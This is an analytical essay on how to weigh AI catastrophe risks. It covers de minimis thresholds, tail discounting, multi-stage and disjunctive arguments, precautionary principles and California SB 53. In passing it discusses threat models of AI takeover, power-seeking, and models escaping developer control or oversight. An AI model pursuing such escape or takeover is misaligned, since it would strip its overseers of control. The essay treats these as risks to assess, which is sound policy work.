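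The change could also be negative. If the attacks led to regulation that lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000, the formula would count them as good overall, despite the 100,000 deaths. Vredenburgh argues that a regulator who deliberately kept safety rules weak, hoping that an accident would build support for an AI ban, would be using the victims merely as a means. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they favour using accidents that have already happened to win support for a ban, not causing accidents. The formula measures expected harm but doesn't determine which ways of reducing it are permissible.

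### Survival with very low wellbeing

Cappelen and colleagues originally defined an existential threat as one that could kill all or part of humanity, or seriously threaten people's autonomy. Vredenburgh objects that this leaves out wellbeing. If AI systems competed with people for resources, people might survive with lives so poor that the result would be on a par with extinction. Suppose no one died, but everyone's wellbeing fell permanently to 5% of what it would otherwise have been. If the population stayed the same, the future would lose 95% of its value.

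Cappelen and colleagues accept that their definition left out this outcome, but doubt it is likely compared with extinction. If people control AI, or the two coexist peacefully, it is hard to see why people would stay so badly off. If AI systems control people and want their resources, they have little reason to stop taking them once people have only enough to survive.

That reply may be too quick. Responding to a different critic, Cappelen and colleagues describe a future in which AI systems that care about people bargain with others that don't, and humanity survives on the first group's share of resources. If that share were small enough, people could live very badly without any AI system intending it.

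A loss of wellbeing can also be partial. If AI made every future life 1% worse, the loss to the future would equal the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction. In any one year, the harm might look moderate. Even someone who thinks it doesn't matter whether future people exist could object to it, because it would make life worse for the people who do exist.

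## How small must a probability be before it can be ignored?

If extinction would mean the loss of 100 trillion lives, a one-in-a-billion chance of it has the same expected harm as 100,000 certain deaths. An imaginative person can think of a way for almost any decision to have about that chance of causing extinction, so a regulator that considered only expected harm might spend most of its time on far-fetched scenarios. A de minimis threshold, a probability below which people may ignore a risk, would prevent this. But many risks below the threshold can add up to one that is well above it.

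### Why anyone wants a threshold

Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines a stranger who demands your wallet and threatens to order a nuclear strike if you refuse. The threat is almost certainly empty. But if there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it is real, and the resulting war would kill several billion people, refusing leads to several deaths in expectation. Anyone who minimises expected harm must therefore hand over the wallet. Lowering the probability to one in a hundred billion may not change this conclusion, since counting future generations can make the loss thousands of times larger.

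By the same reasoning, tiny chances of catastrophe could decide ordinary choices. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, describes a shopper choosing between two grocery shops. The route to one passes closer to some diplomatic buildings, so there is a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and indirectly starting a nuclear war. Smith thinks the shopper should choose based on distance and prices. On this view, ignoring the risk of war saves time and can also prevent a wrong decision.

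Proposals for a threshold go back to the eighteenth century. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, credits the idea to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli and discusses three specific numbers:

| Proposed by | Threshold | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day, which reasonable people ignore |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day |
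| Monton (2019) | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly the chance that a fair coin lands tails 50 times in a row |

Buffon's threshold is about 200 billion times higher than Monton's. The stranger's threat has a probability of one in a billion, which is below both of the older thresholds but two million times above Monton's. But Buffon's threshold would also let us ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance that everyone on Earth dies, which is 400,000 expected deaths. A threshold low enough to make us count that risk may be too low to let us dismiss the stranger's threat.

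Monton accepts that the threshold for ignoring a probability is partly subjective, though a threshold of one half would be irrational. A subjective threshold is easier to accept for someone's own bets than for a government deciding which risks other people must bear.

*Against the De Minimis Principle* (Lundgren and Stefánsson, 2020) reviews several attempts by risk managers to avoid picking a number. One is to ignore any man-made risk that is no greater than its natural level, but natural risks such as radon can be dangerous, and AI-enabled fraud has no natural level. Another is to ignore a risk if nobody could later establish whether the harm had happened. Suppose a substance adds half a percentage point to people's chance of dying. If the chance was previously close to zero, the victims are easy to identify, but if it was 10%, the extra deaths can't be distinguished from random variation,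 even though the substance kills just as many people.

### A thousand risks of 1 in 20,000

Suppose AI could help start a pandemic in a thousand different ways, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance, and that at most one of them will happen. Each chance is below Buffon's threshold, so someone who checks them one by one may ignore them all. But the total chance of a pandemic is 1,000 ÷ 20,000, or 5%. If the pandemic would kill a million people, that person has ignored 50,000 expected deaths.

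If they group the same possibilities in pairs, they have 500 risks of 1 in 10,000. None of these is below the threshold, so they must consider every one. Dividing a harm into parts doesn't change its expected size, but under a threshold, the division can determine whether the harm is counted at all.

Smith gives the example of an area where one in 10,000 houses has asbestos in its walls, blue in half of those houses and brown in the other half. Suppose an owner who wants to drill a hole may ignore any probability below 1 in 15,000. The owner may then ignore the risk of blue asbestos and the risk of brown asbestos, since each is 1 in 20,000, but may not ignore the 1 in 10,000 risk of asbestos of either kind.

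Kosonen applies the problem to extinction. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at 1 in 10. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1 in 9 million for any given hour, far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds. To get below Monton's threshold, the century has to be divided into shorter intervals, of about 16 microseconds. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says it would be "mad" to ignore a high risk on these grounds, but that it is hard to see how a simple threshold can avoid doing so.

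One possible fix is to always divide the possibilities in the same way. Smith considers using the most detailed description available, since it includes the most information. But with enough detail, every outcome, good or bad, falls below the threshold, leaving nothing to base a decision on.

Pruss (2022) illustrates this with a game that picks a random whole number, starting from −1, and pays that many dollars. If the highest number is a million, the average prize is about $500,000, but each result has only about a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who ignored every result with a probability below Buffon's threshold would see no reason to play.

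Kosonen also considers treating equally good outcomes as the same outcome. This works for the asbestos, because both kinds are equally harmful, but not for extinction. Extinction on 16 February is very slightly less bad than on 15 February, so each date would count as a separate outcome.

Another idea is to limit the total probability that a person may ignore. With a limit of 1 in 10,000, they could ignore only two of the thousand pandemics. Pruss points out that such a limit doesn't determine which possibilities to ignore. If one pandemic would kill a billion people and the others a million each, it matters a lot whether the deadliest one is among the two ignored.

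### One town or the whole world?

Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that whether a risk is negligible also depends on how many people face it. A one-in-a-trillion lifetime risk of death sounds trivial, but it would kill about 100 million people in a population of 10^20. Any sensible threshold therefore has to depend on population size, so we also have to decide which population to count.

Suppose a new chemical gives each of the world's eight billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of dying. In a town of 10,000 people, the chance that it kills anyone is 1 in 100,000, so the town may ignore it under Buffon's threshold. If every town reasons this way, the whole world ignores a chemical that would kill eight people on average and has a 99.97% chance of killing at least one.

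Lundgren and Stefánsson assume that a practically certain death is not negligible. A threshold applied to each small risk separately would permit such deaths, so it should be applied to the risk to the whole population, including people exposed in later years. But a regulator would then have to consider the chemical together with all the others that companies are likely to introduce, which nobody can forecast, so the threshold becomes unusable. An AI regulator would face the same choice between judging one product at a time and forecasting everything that other developers will release.

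Aven and Seif defended the principle in a published reply. They describe it as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice" (quoted in Stefánsson and Lundgren 2022, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*). Ignoring a small risk only when good evidence supports the low estimate may not strengthen this defence, because Lundgren and Stefánsson had already argued that their dilemma arises at every level of confidence. The towns, for example, could all know the chemical's risk precisely.

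An inspector can't investigate everything, so a rough threshold could still be a reasonable way to choose what to look at first, provided that someone occasionally checks the total. But this justifies the threshold only as a way to save effort, and gives no reason to think that the risks below it don't matter.

### Trimming the tails

Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, describe tail discounting, a more careful version of the threshold. The decision-maker ranks the possible outcomes of a choice from worst to best, then ignores a small slice of probability at each end except to break ties.

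This largely solves the division problem within a single decision, because describing the outcomes in more detail doesn't change their order. If the thousand pandemics are the worst things that could happen, they together make up the worst 5% of the probability, and ignoring the worst 1 in 10,000 still leaves 4.99%. Kosonen adds that tail discounting might not ignore extinction even if it were very improbable. If there is a large enough chance of something worse, such as a future full of suffering, extinction falls outside the part of the tail that is ignored.

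However, the results are very strange near the threshold. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, a 0.99 in 10,000 chance that everyone dies counts as no worse than a 1.01 in 10,000 chance that one person has an hour of pain.

Kosonen's main objection is that people who use tail discounting will pay to give up options they would want. Suppose someone ignores the worst 1% and the best 1% of outcomes. They hold a ticket with a 98% chance of paying $1 and a 2% chance of leading to a coin toss, in which they win $1 or lose $1 million. If the toss comes up, they can cancel it for free.

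If they give up the right to cancel, they ignore the 1% chance of losing $1 million and value the ticket at $1. If they keep the right, they know they would cancel once the chance of the loss had risen to 50%. The ticket then has a 2% chance of paying nothing, and after trimming it is worth about 99 cents. They would therefore pay up to a cent to give up their protection against a ruinous loss, and would do the same if the loss were $1 billion.

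Tail discounting also does not solve the problem of the towns. If a thousand AI developers each make a decision with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of disaster, each may ignore that chance, but the chance of at least one disaster is still 4.9%.

### Ignoring what would be abnormal

Smith's own solution uses abnormality instead of probability to decide what to ignore. An outcome is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. A death caused by a short drive to the pharmacy would need one, such as failed brakes or a pedestrian running into the road. If a randomly drawn ticket condemns someone to death, no special explanation is needed, because some ticket had to come up. Smith therefore thinks that a driver fetching painkillers for a friend may ignore the risk of killing somebody, but that nobody may run a death lottery to get the painkillers, however many tickets it has. Probability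 still determines how much weight to give the outcomes that are not ignored.

Smith calls this kind of risk "normic", and it avoids the asbestos problem. "Blue or brown asbestos" is only as abnormal as the less abnormal kind, so if we must consider asbestos, we must consider at least one kind.

But the same rule prevents normic risks from adding up. Smith describes a damaged building with 20 roof supports, all of which must hold. Engineers have tested each support carefully, so a failure would need an explanation. If each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of collapsing. In normic terms, the collapse is no riskier than the failure of one support, so a tenant might be allowed to ignore it. Smith leaves this problem open. Under a stricter threshold, the tenant would have to consider the collapse, but the threshold could seem ad hoc without an independent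 reason for it.

The thousand pandemics could have the same structure. If each pandemic would need a special explanation, we might be allowed to ignore them all despite the 5% total. Normic risk gives a consistent answer, but it seems to be the wrong answer for harms that build up.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object that some of the most severe risks are highly abnormal, such as extreme levels of radon in building materials. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. A high radon level needs no special explanation if all we know is the average level, but it does if the materials have passed thorough tests. Smith accepts that people may sometimes ignore even extreme risks, as in the grocery example, but doesn't require them to.

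### Rounding down vague estimates

Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* distinguishes small chances that we know from small numbers that mostly express ignorance. We know the chance of getting 50 tails in a row, for example, but not the chance that a stranger can start a nuclear war. Calling that chance "one in a billion" is little more than a way of saying that it is very unlikely.

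Evidence about remote risks can be too coarse to distinguish a tiny probability from zero, just as a ruler marked only in centimetres can't reliably distinguish 10.4 from 10.6 cm. If the evidence supports any probability from zero to 1 in 900 million, Rethink Priorities argues, we may be allowed to treat the risk as zero. The threshold then depends on how precise the evidence is, which is less arbitrary than basing it on the life expectancy of middle-aged men. This approach would also keep the thousand pandemics in the calculation if we had good evidence that each had a 1 in 20,000 probability.

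The hardest case for the view that small probabilities can be rounded down to zero is an asteroid that will destroy all life on Earth. People could build a billion missiles, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting it. If these chances are independent and everyone fires, there is a 63% chance that at least one missile works. But if each person rounds their own missile's chance down to zero, nobody fires. Vaguer evidence doesn't help this view much, because knowing only that a missile's chance is between zero and 1 in 900 million still seems a poor reason not to fire it.

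Rethink Priorities replies that wasting a missile is a much smaller mistake than letting the asteroid hit, so people should act on a higher probability within the range. Rounding down is more reasonable when either acting or not acting could be a serious mistake, for example if terrorists might steal the missile and use it to steer an asteroid towards Earth. This advice is sensible, but it makes the decision depend on the stakes as well as the evidence.

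We can also have good evidence about a total when our evidence about each part is imprecise. An insurer may know how many houses burn down each year much more precisely than how many burn down because of any one rare fault. If it rounded the probability of a fire from each rare fault down to zero, it would discard some of what it knows about the total.

### A paradox for every threshold

Anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure that ignores the stranger's threat but not every result in Pruss's game. Such procedures seem either to let tiny chances of enormous value dominate after all or to produce circular preferences, and Kosonen finds examples of both. Under tail discounting, one should pay a stranger who promises a vast reward by magic, as long as there is a large enough chance of an equally good outcome from some other source. Ignoring improbable states of the world,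 instead of improbable outcomes, can make preferences circular.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty is more general. In their main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with 99.9% probability, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, so the person almost certainly dies at once.

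The argument resembles Norcross's steps from a death to a headache, except that each step reduces the probability of the outcome instead of its severity. It also works for harms. A 99.9% chance of ten deaths seems worse than one certain death, and a 99.8% chance of a hundred deaths seems worse still. If we continue for long enough, we conclude that a tiny chance of some enormous number of deaths is worse than one certain death.

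Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory has to accept one of three things:

- Tiny probabilities can outweigh any certain loss or gain, if the amount at stake is large enough. They call this recklessness.
- At some point, a slightly lower probability matters more than any increase in what is at stake. They call this timidity.
- A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

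Tail discounting is timid, and it still doesn't eliminate long shots. With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 can still outweigh any certain loss if the disaster is big enough. Recklessness has problems too, because with a few weak assumptions it implies preferring any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. The paradox therefore makes it unlikely that any threshold will avoid absurd results, but it doesn't show that we must count every tiny probability.

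### AI harms above and below the threshold

None of this justifies ignoring an AI harm with a probability of several per cent. The lowest chance of catastrophe in Saeri and colleagues' survey, even with mitigations, was 5%, which is 500 times Buffon's threshold. The lowest of the tournament forecasts they cite, for an AI disaster that kills 800 million people by 2030, was 0.01%. That equals Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, and he ignored only smaller chances. People who think these estimates are far too high may be right, but they need to argue that the estimates are wrong rather than dismiss the risks as de minimis.

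When harms can combine into a catastrophe, the probability to compare with a threshold is the chance that enough of them happen to cause one. In the earlier example of ten independent harms with a 30% chance each, the chance that all ten happen is about 1 in 169,000, just below Condorcet's threshold. But if six are enough for a catastrophe, the relevant probability is the 5% chance that six or more happen.

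A threshold can also cause trouble when someone applies it to how much a decision changes a risk instead of to the risk itself. According to *Summary*, a forum post about Kosonen's work, spending $1 billion on AI safety would plausibly reduce the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. A reduction of 1 in 100,000 is small enough to ignore under Buffon's threshold, but not under Condorcet's. Even if only the eight billion people alive matter, it is equivalent to saving 80,000 lives at $12,500 each, about a thousandth of the value the US Department of Transportation places on a life. Kosonen answers that people should consider what they can achieve together, as with the missiles.

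Thresholds are more relevant to long lists of remote scenarios. A thousand AI disasters at one in a million each have a combined chance of up to 0.1%, ten times Buffon's threshold, so it would be a mistake to dismiss each one separately for falling below it. But anyone can make such a list longer by inventing scenarios, and the one-in-a-million figures may be guesses that we can't distinguish from zero on the evidence. It is better to estimate the chance of the whole group first, for example by asking how likely AI is to cause a pandemic by any route. If that chance is negligible for everyone exposed and over the whole period in question, there is little point in examining each scenario.

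## How strong is a case built from many merely plausible claims?

Three independent claims, each with a 50% chance of being true, can make a conclusion likely or unlikely, depending on how it relies on them. If the conclusion requires all three, its probability is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If any one is sufficient, its probability is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Arguments about AI risk often mix the two structures, so we learn little from counting a paper's plausible points until we know which ones the conclusion requires and which are sufficient alone.

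### Bales's three required claims

The polycrisis model is right only if three claims are true: enough AI harms happen, they make one another much worse, and the result is an existential catastrophe. Bales argues that each claim is plausible. If "plausible" means a 50% chance, and the claims are independent, the model has a 12.5% chance of being right. Each claim would need a probability of about 79% for the model to be more likely right than wrong. If "plausible" means only a 10% chance, the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

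The claims are probably not independent, because serious harms have more chances to interact when there are many of them. The chance that all three claims are true is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first is true, times the chance of the third if both are true. If those chances are 50%, 80% and 60%, the result is 24%. However the claims depend on each other, the result can't be higher than the chance that the least likely claim is true on its own.

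Each required claim can also be true in several ways. Bales's argument needs only enough of the harms to happen, some of the four mechanisms by which they might weaken society's response, and one of the three routes to catastrophe. Suppose there is a 90% chance of enough harms, each of the four mechanisms has an independent 30% chance of making them much worse, and each of the three routes then has an independent 5% chance of leading to catastrophe. The probability that enough harms happen, at least one mechanism makes them much worse, and at least one route leads to catastrophe is 0.9 × 0.76 × 0.143, or 9.8%.

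Better evidence for the first claim would hardly change this figure. If the harms were certain, it would rise only to 10.8%, whereas halving the chance of each route to catastrophe would cut it to 5%. Bales cites a lot of research on the separate harms but accepts that any argument about the final step is speculative, so the evidence is weakest for the step that affects the figure most.

The model also depends on starting assumptions about the balance of power and the pace of change, which Bales doesn't argue for. If those assumptions have a 60% chance of holding, 9.8% becomes 5.9%, and the chance of catastrophe in futures where they don't hold has to be added separately.

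### Splitting a claim until it looks impossible

In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gives about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* uses the nomination to illustrate a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that anyone can make an event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages.

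Multiplying the probabilities of the stages is valid if each one assumes that the earlier stages have gone well, but people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. For example, a candidate who has survived five stages is clearly stronger than most people thought at the start, and the estimated chance of surviving the sixth should reflect that. People may also treat a stage as required when there is a way around it.

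People tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%, though the stages of a long chain often need them. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and someone splits it into ten equally likely stages. Each stage then has about a 95% chance, given the ones before it. A cautious person who puts each stage at 85% gets 20% for the whole event. If they split the same event into twenty stages and still put each at 85%, they get 4%.

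One of Yudkowsky's examples was jefftk's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk agrees that people can misuse the method and quotes Yudkowsky's warning that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. A critic of the polycrisis model could do this by dividing "the harms cause a catastrophe" into ten steps and giving each a moderate probability.

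### Adding alternatives until it looks certain

Someone who wants to make a danger look likely can instead keep adding ways for it to happen. Twenty independent scenarios at 5% each give a 64% chance of at least one, and sixty give 95%. If the true figure for each scenario is 0.5%, the totals are only 10% and 26%. People who are reluctant to say 99% may be just as reluctant to say 0.5%. The scenarios on a long list also tend to overlap, so treating them as independent inflates the total further.

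Older arguments about AI takeover include both structures. Joe Carlsmith's 2022 report on power-seeking AI argues from a series of premises that must all be true. Kaj Sotala has described "disjunctive" scenarios, in which AI could cause a catastrophe by any of several routes. Splitting the argument into too many premises could make Carlsmith's conclusion look less likely than it is, and listing too many routes could make Sotala's look more likely than it is.

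*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might prevent extremely powerful AI, or people might ban it. If such AI is built anyway, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Any one of these is enough for humanity to survive, so AI destroys humanity only if all four fail.

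If each has a 50% chance of succeeding when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. An optimist who gives each a 90% chance gets 0.01%, and a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 66%. They disagree by a factor of nine about whether each safeguard will fail, but by a factor of 6,561 about whether humanity will be destroyed. (The paper describes this as the difference in the chance of survival, which is really only about threefold.)

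Cappelen and colleagues think the chance of destruction is at least 5%. Someone who gives an 80% chance that extremely powerful AI never arrives can keep the total below 5% only by also believing that humanity has a more than 75% chance of surviving if it does. Working this out is a useful check on casual optimism. Each probability also has to be estimated as if the earlier safeguards have failed. AI systems in conflict with people would be harder to oversee, so someone who estimates the chance that oversight works without assuming that conflict will probably be too hopeful.

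But there may be more than four ways of surviving. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that leaving some out makes the estimate an upper bound. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and agree to add a fifth way, in which AI systems that share human goals restrain those that don't. If it had a 50% chance of working after the other four failed, the 6.25% would fall to about 3%.

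They doubt that the overestimate is large, and compare their method to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter has covered most of the reasons the friend might stay away. The comparison is a little generous to their method, because people have been to many parties but have never lived alongside extremely powerful AI. Their list of dangers is also incomplete, since they acknowledge that a race to build AI could lead to nuclear war before anyone builds a powerful system but leave this out of their calculation.

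### Many weak arguments or one strong one?

Some people try to settle a difficult question with one strong argument, while others use many weak ones that support the same conclusion. Likelihood ratios show when the weak arguments add up. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Multiplying the claim's current odds by this ratio gives its new odds.

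Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI-enabled fraud doubled last year, which is odds of 1 to 9. Six newspapers then report that it did, and each report is twice as likely if the claim is true. What we should conclude depends on where the newspapers got their information:

| Source of the six reports | Combined likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| Six independent investigations | 64 | 88% |
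| Three surveys, each behind two reports | 8 | 47% |
| One survey behind all six | 2 | 18% |

"Independent" here means that once we know whether fraud doubled, one report gives us no further information about the contents of the others. Selection can make the evidence even weaker. Someone who searches only for reports of rising fraud might find six whether or not fraud had doubled, so finding them would be almost no evidence that it had.

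Bales thinks the case for studying such threats is more robust because Kasirzadeh's related argument uses a different framing and different evidence. That is right insofar as the two arguments would fail for different reasons. But both were written to describe how AI could lead to disaster, so they may leave out the same sources of recovery. Together they probably provide more support than one argument but less than two independent ones.

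A single argument with a likelihood ratio of 64 would support the fraud claim as strongly as the six independent reports. Suppose every argument, weak or strong, has a 30% chance of containing a hidden flaw that makes it worthless. The probability of fraud then averages roughly 65% in either case. The two cases differ in how far the probability falls when we find a flaw. It falls from 88% back to 10% if the strong argument fails, but only to 78% if one of the six weak ones does.

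A case built from many weak arguments is therefore useful on a subject like AI risk, where new evidence keeps undermining old assumptions. But weak arguments are easy to find for almost any position, and few people will check all of them carefully.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguishes two ways of making decisions. In "sequence thinking", a person breaks a question into parts, makes a best guess about each and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In "cluster thinking", they look at the decision from several perspectives and limit the influence of any perspective that is very uncertain. Karnofsky sees value in both but prefers cluster thinking for the final decision.

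A sequence thinker would estimate the probability of each of Bales's three claims, then multiply these together and by the size of the loss. If the loss is guessed to be 100 trillion future lives, that one guess could determine the answer. A cluster thinker would also consider how often societies have recovered from several crises at once, how well past predictions of collapse have done, and whether a proposed safeguard would be worth having anyway. This makes it harder for one bad guess to determine the answer. However, the weights given to these perspectives are often unstated, which makes them hard to criticise, and perspectives based on the past may all miss an unprecedented danger.

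### What does "plausible" justify?

Bales justifies further study of the polycrisis model by comparing such study to NASA's risk planning. NASA doesn't have to prove that a mission will fail before examining how it could. Bales suggests that any mitigation might focus on preventing the concentration of power and protecting society's ability to cooperate, but does not claim to have shown that mitigation is needed.

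The comparison is a good reason to investigate a danger before anyone can prove it. It is less helpful for deciding when to stop, because engineers can test a suspect valve until they know how often it fails, but researchers can't test a polycrisis this way.

A plausible claim isn't necessarily probable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes the philosopher David Resnik's view that a threat can be plausible because it fits well with existing theories or resembles past cases, even if it is almost certain not to happen. Plausibility in this sense can't be multiplied, and claims that are each plausible may not be plausible together. In a lottery with a thousand tickets and one guaranteed winner, it is plausible that any given ticket will lose, but they can't all lose.

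How plausible a danger must be to justify acting on it depends on the proposed action. To justify a study, we would need to know its cost, the chance that its results would change a decision, and how much better the new decision would be. If no result could change what anyone does, the study isn't worth paying for as a guide to action, however plausible the danger.

Mitigation requires an estimate of how much a measure would reduce the risk, which is different from the size of the risk. Limits on the concentration of power might be worth having even without a polycrisis, in which case the model's plausibility would matter less. A ban requires still more evidence, including evidence about what people would lose without the technology, whether other countries would keep developing it, and what dangers the ban would create.

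### How much evidence do precautionary principles require?

Under a precautionary principle, decision-makers should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. In the best-known version, from the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. If governments applied this principle to AI, they could not dismiss a polycrisis merely because nobody had proved one would happen. But they would still need some estimate of the danger to judge whether a measure was cost-effective.

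The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautionary measures and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. A still stronger version, quoted in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), would phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism.

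Bales's routes to catastrophe might be enough to justify restricting AI under that version. But if AI could plausibly help stop a deadly pandemic, the same version might also forbid the restriction. The philosopher Daniel Steel therefore requires a principle to be consistent, meaning that it must not rule out the same precaution it requires. Steel would first choose a safety target, and then the least demanding standard of evidence that keeps the principle consistent.

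Alan Randall's version varies the standard of evidence with the response, requiring less for a remedy that is likely to reveal more about the threat. By this reasoning, weak evidence could be enough to start monitoring AI harms but not to ban AI.

Stephen Gardiner uses a different rule, "maximin", which selects the option with the best worst case. Without limits, it would choose a gamble that pays either 6 or 7 over one that pays either 5 or 15. Gardiner restricts the rule to cases where probabilities are unknown or very unreliable, the rejected options could have unacceptable results, and people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. The threats must also be "realistic". The condition about gains would be hard to meet for AI, since many people care a lot about possible medical advances. The word "realistic" also doesn't specify how much evidence a threat needs.

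### Permitting each chemical but forbidding the set

Suppose a precautionary principle forbids any chance of environmental catastrophe above 1%, but allows smaller risks when the benefits are large enough. A regulator considers ten useful farm chemicals, each with an independent 0.2% chance of causing such a catastrophe. Each is acceptable alone, but together they carry a risk of about 2%, so the regulator can't permit all ten, even though the chemicals don't interact.

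Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves that this kind of conflict is hard to avoid. The conflict involves the principle that if one option is at least as good as another in every separate respect, it should be at least as good overall. For example, someone who prefers Boston to Miami in every season should prefer living in Boston all year. The principle can fail when the parts affect one another. A person might prefer having a few drinks on any given evening, but would rather never drink than drink every evening. Stefánsson's result holds even without such effects.

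Replacing the fixed threshold with a rule that ignores small increases in risk causes a different problem, circular preferences. Each added chemical may then be worth its small extra risk, so ten are better than nine, nine are better than eight, and so on down to none. But the difference in risk between ten and none is large enough to matter, so none is better than ten.

The fixed threshold avoids this circle, but like a de minimis threshold for a whole population, it requires the regulator to forecast every chemical that anyone will propose. A defender of the principle could avoid the problem by refusing all trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary benefits, which Stefánsson considers too extreme to take seriously. They could also apply the principle only when nobody can say which outcomes are more likely, but Stefánsson thinks we are almost never that ignorant.

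In a later paper, *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson accepts that many other decision rules also give conflicting advice when trivial harms add up. The paper mainly criticises a version of the precautionary principle that gives absolute priority to reducing the chance of catastrophe. Suppose a government following this version defines a catastrophe as a certain number of intensive-care patients. It may let economic benefits outweigh a risk of one patient fewer than that number. But if a single unreliable expert suggests there is a remote chance of one more patient, no economic benefit can outweigh that chance.

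The same rule would work badly with a $100 billion threshold for AI catastrophes. Benefits could outweigh a risk of losing $99.9 billion, but no benefit could outweigh even a tiny chance of losing slightly more.

Vredenburgh finds the chemicals problem in AI policy. If a government judges one AI system at a time, the added risk of extinction will usually look tiny and the benefits large, so a precautionary principle will permit or even favour the system. If the government judges all such systems together, the principle may call for a ban. The principle doesn't determine which approach the government should take, and Vredenburgh doubts that politicians will choose to judge the systems together.

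Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a political problem but think an ideal decision-maker could avoid it. Each year of AI development makes further development more likely and existing systems harder to remove, so a decision today should account for those later risks. The total risk will also cross the threshold at some point, even if nobody can tell exactly when.

That may be true, but the regulator would need to keep a running total, and the product that crosses the threshold may be no worse than those before it. With the ten chemicals, the regulator would approve the first five and refuse the sixth, although all ten are equally dangerous.

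## When should laws and decisions count harms together?

Under California's SB 53, the risk that an AI model will kill 51 people in one incident can be a "catastrophic risk", but the risk that it will kill 1,000 people in 1,000 separate incidents cannot. There are good practical reasons for judging incidents separately in a law like this. But anyone deciding whether to adopt a measure that would reduce many harms at once should count them all.

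### California's single-incident rule

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come from "a single incident" in which the model does one of these things:

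- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It escapes the control of its developer or user.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish how they assess and reduce these risks, and face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

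The $1 billion threshold is low compared with others in this field. It is a hundredth of the financial threshold in Saeri and colleagues' survey, and each of the ten $20 billion harms in the running example is 20 times the $1 billion threshold. The rest of the definition excludes most moderate harms. A year of voice-cloning fraud consists of many incidents, and it would often fail the oversight condition too, because people direct much of it. A wage slump involves none of the listed conduct. If California deleted the words "single incident", 1,000 deaths from 1,000 unsupervised cyberattacks could count, but the wage slump still would not.

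The list of conduct is narrow because the bill targets what frontier models add to existing dangers. In *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that a search engine can point someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can guide them through making one. The committee also describes job losses, market concentration and privacy violations, and notes that some of these harms have already happened, but the definition covers none of them.

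This doesn't explain why the deaths must come from one incident, since a new capability could also cause a thousand small disasters. A better reason is that separate harms are hard to attribute. After one disaster, investigators can reconstruct what the model did. But suppose AI-run attacks on hospitals raise deaths from 10,000 a year to 11,000. Statisticians may be confident that AI caused about 1,000 deaths but unable to identify any of the victims or say which company's model was responsible.

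A law that added up all harms would also be hard to apply. If a billion people use a model and it contributes to one death a year for every ten million users, it reaches 50 deaths in six months. Almost any popular product would eventually count as a catastrophic risk, as cars would if California judged them this way. Developers also have to assess the risk in advance. They can test whether a model helps someone build a weapon, but they can't easily forecast the total harm from everything their customers will do.

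SB 53 leaves existing duties and remedies in force, so a company that complies with it can still be liable for ordinary harms caused by fraud or negligence. Those other laws work fairly well when the victim and culprit can be identified, but badly when a million people each lose $50 or when the harm is a gradual loss of public trust.

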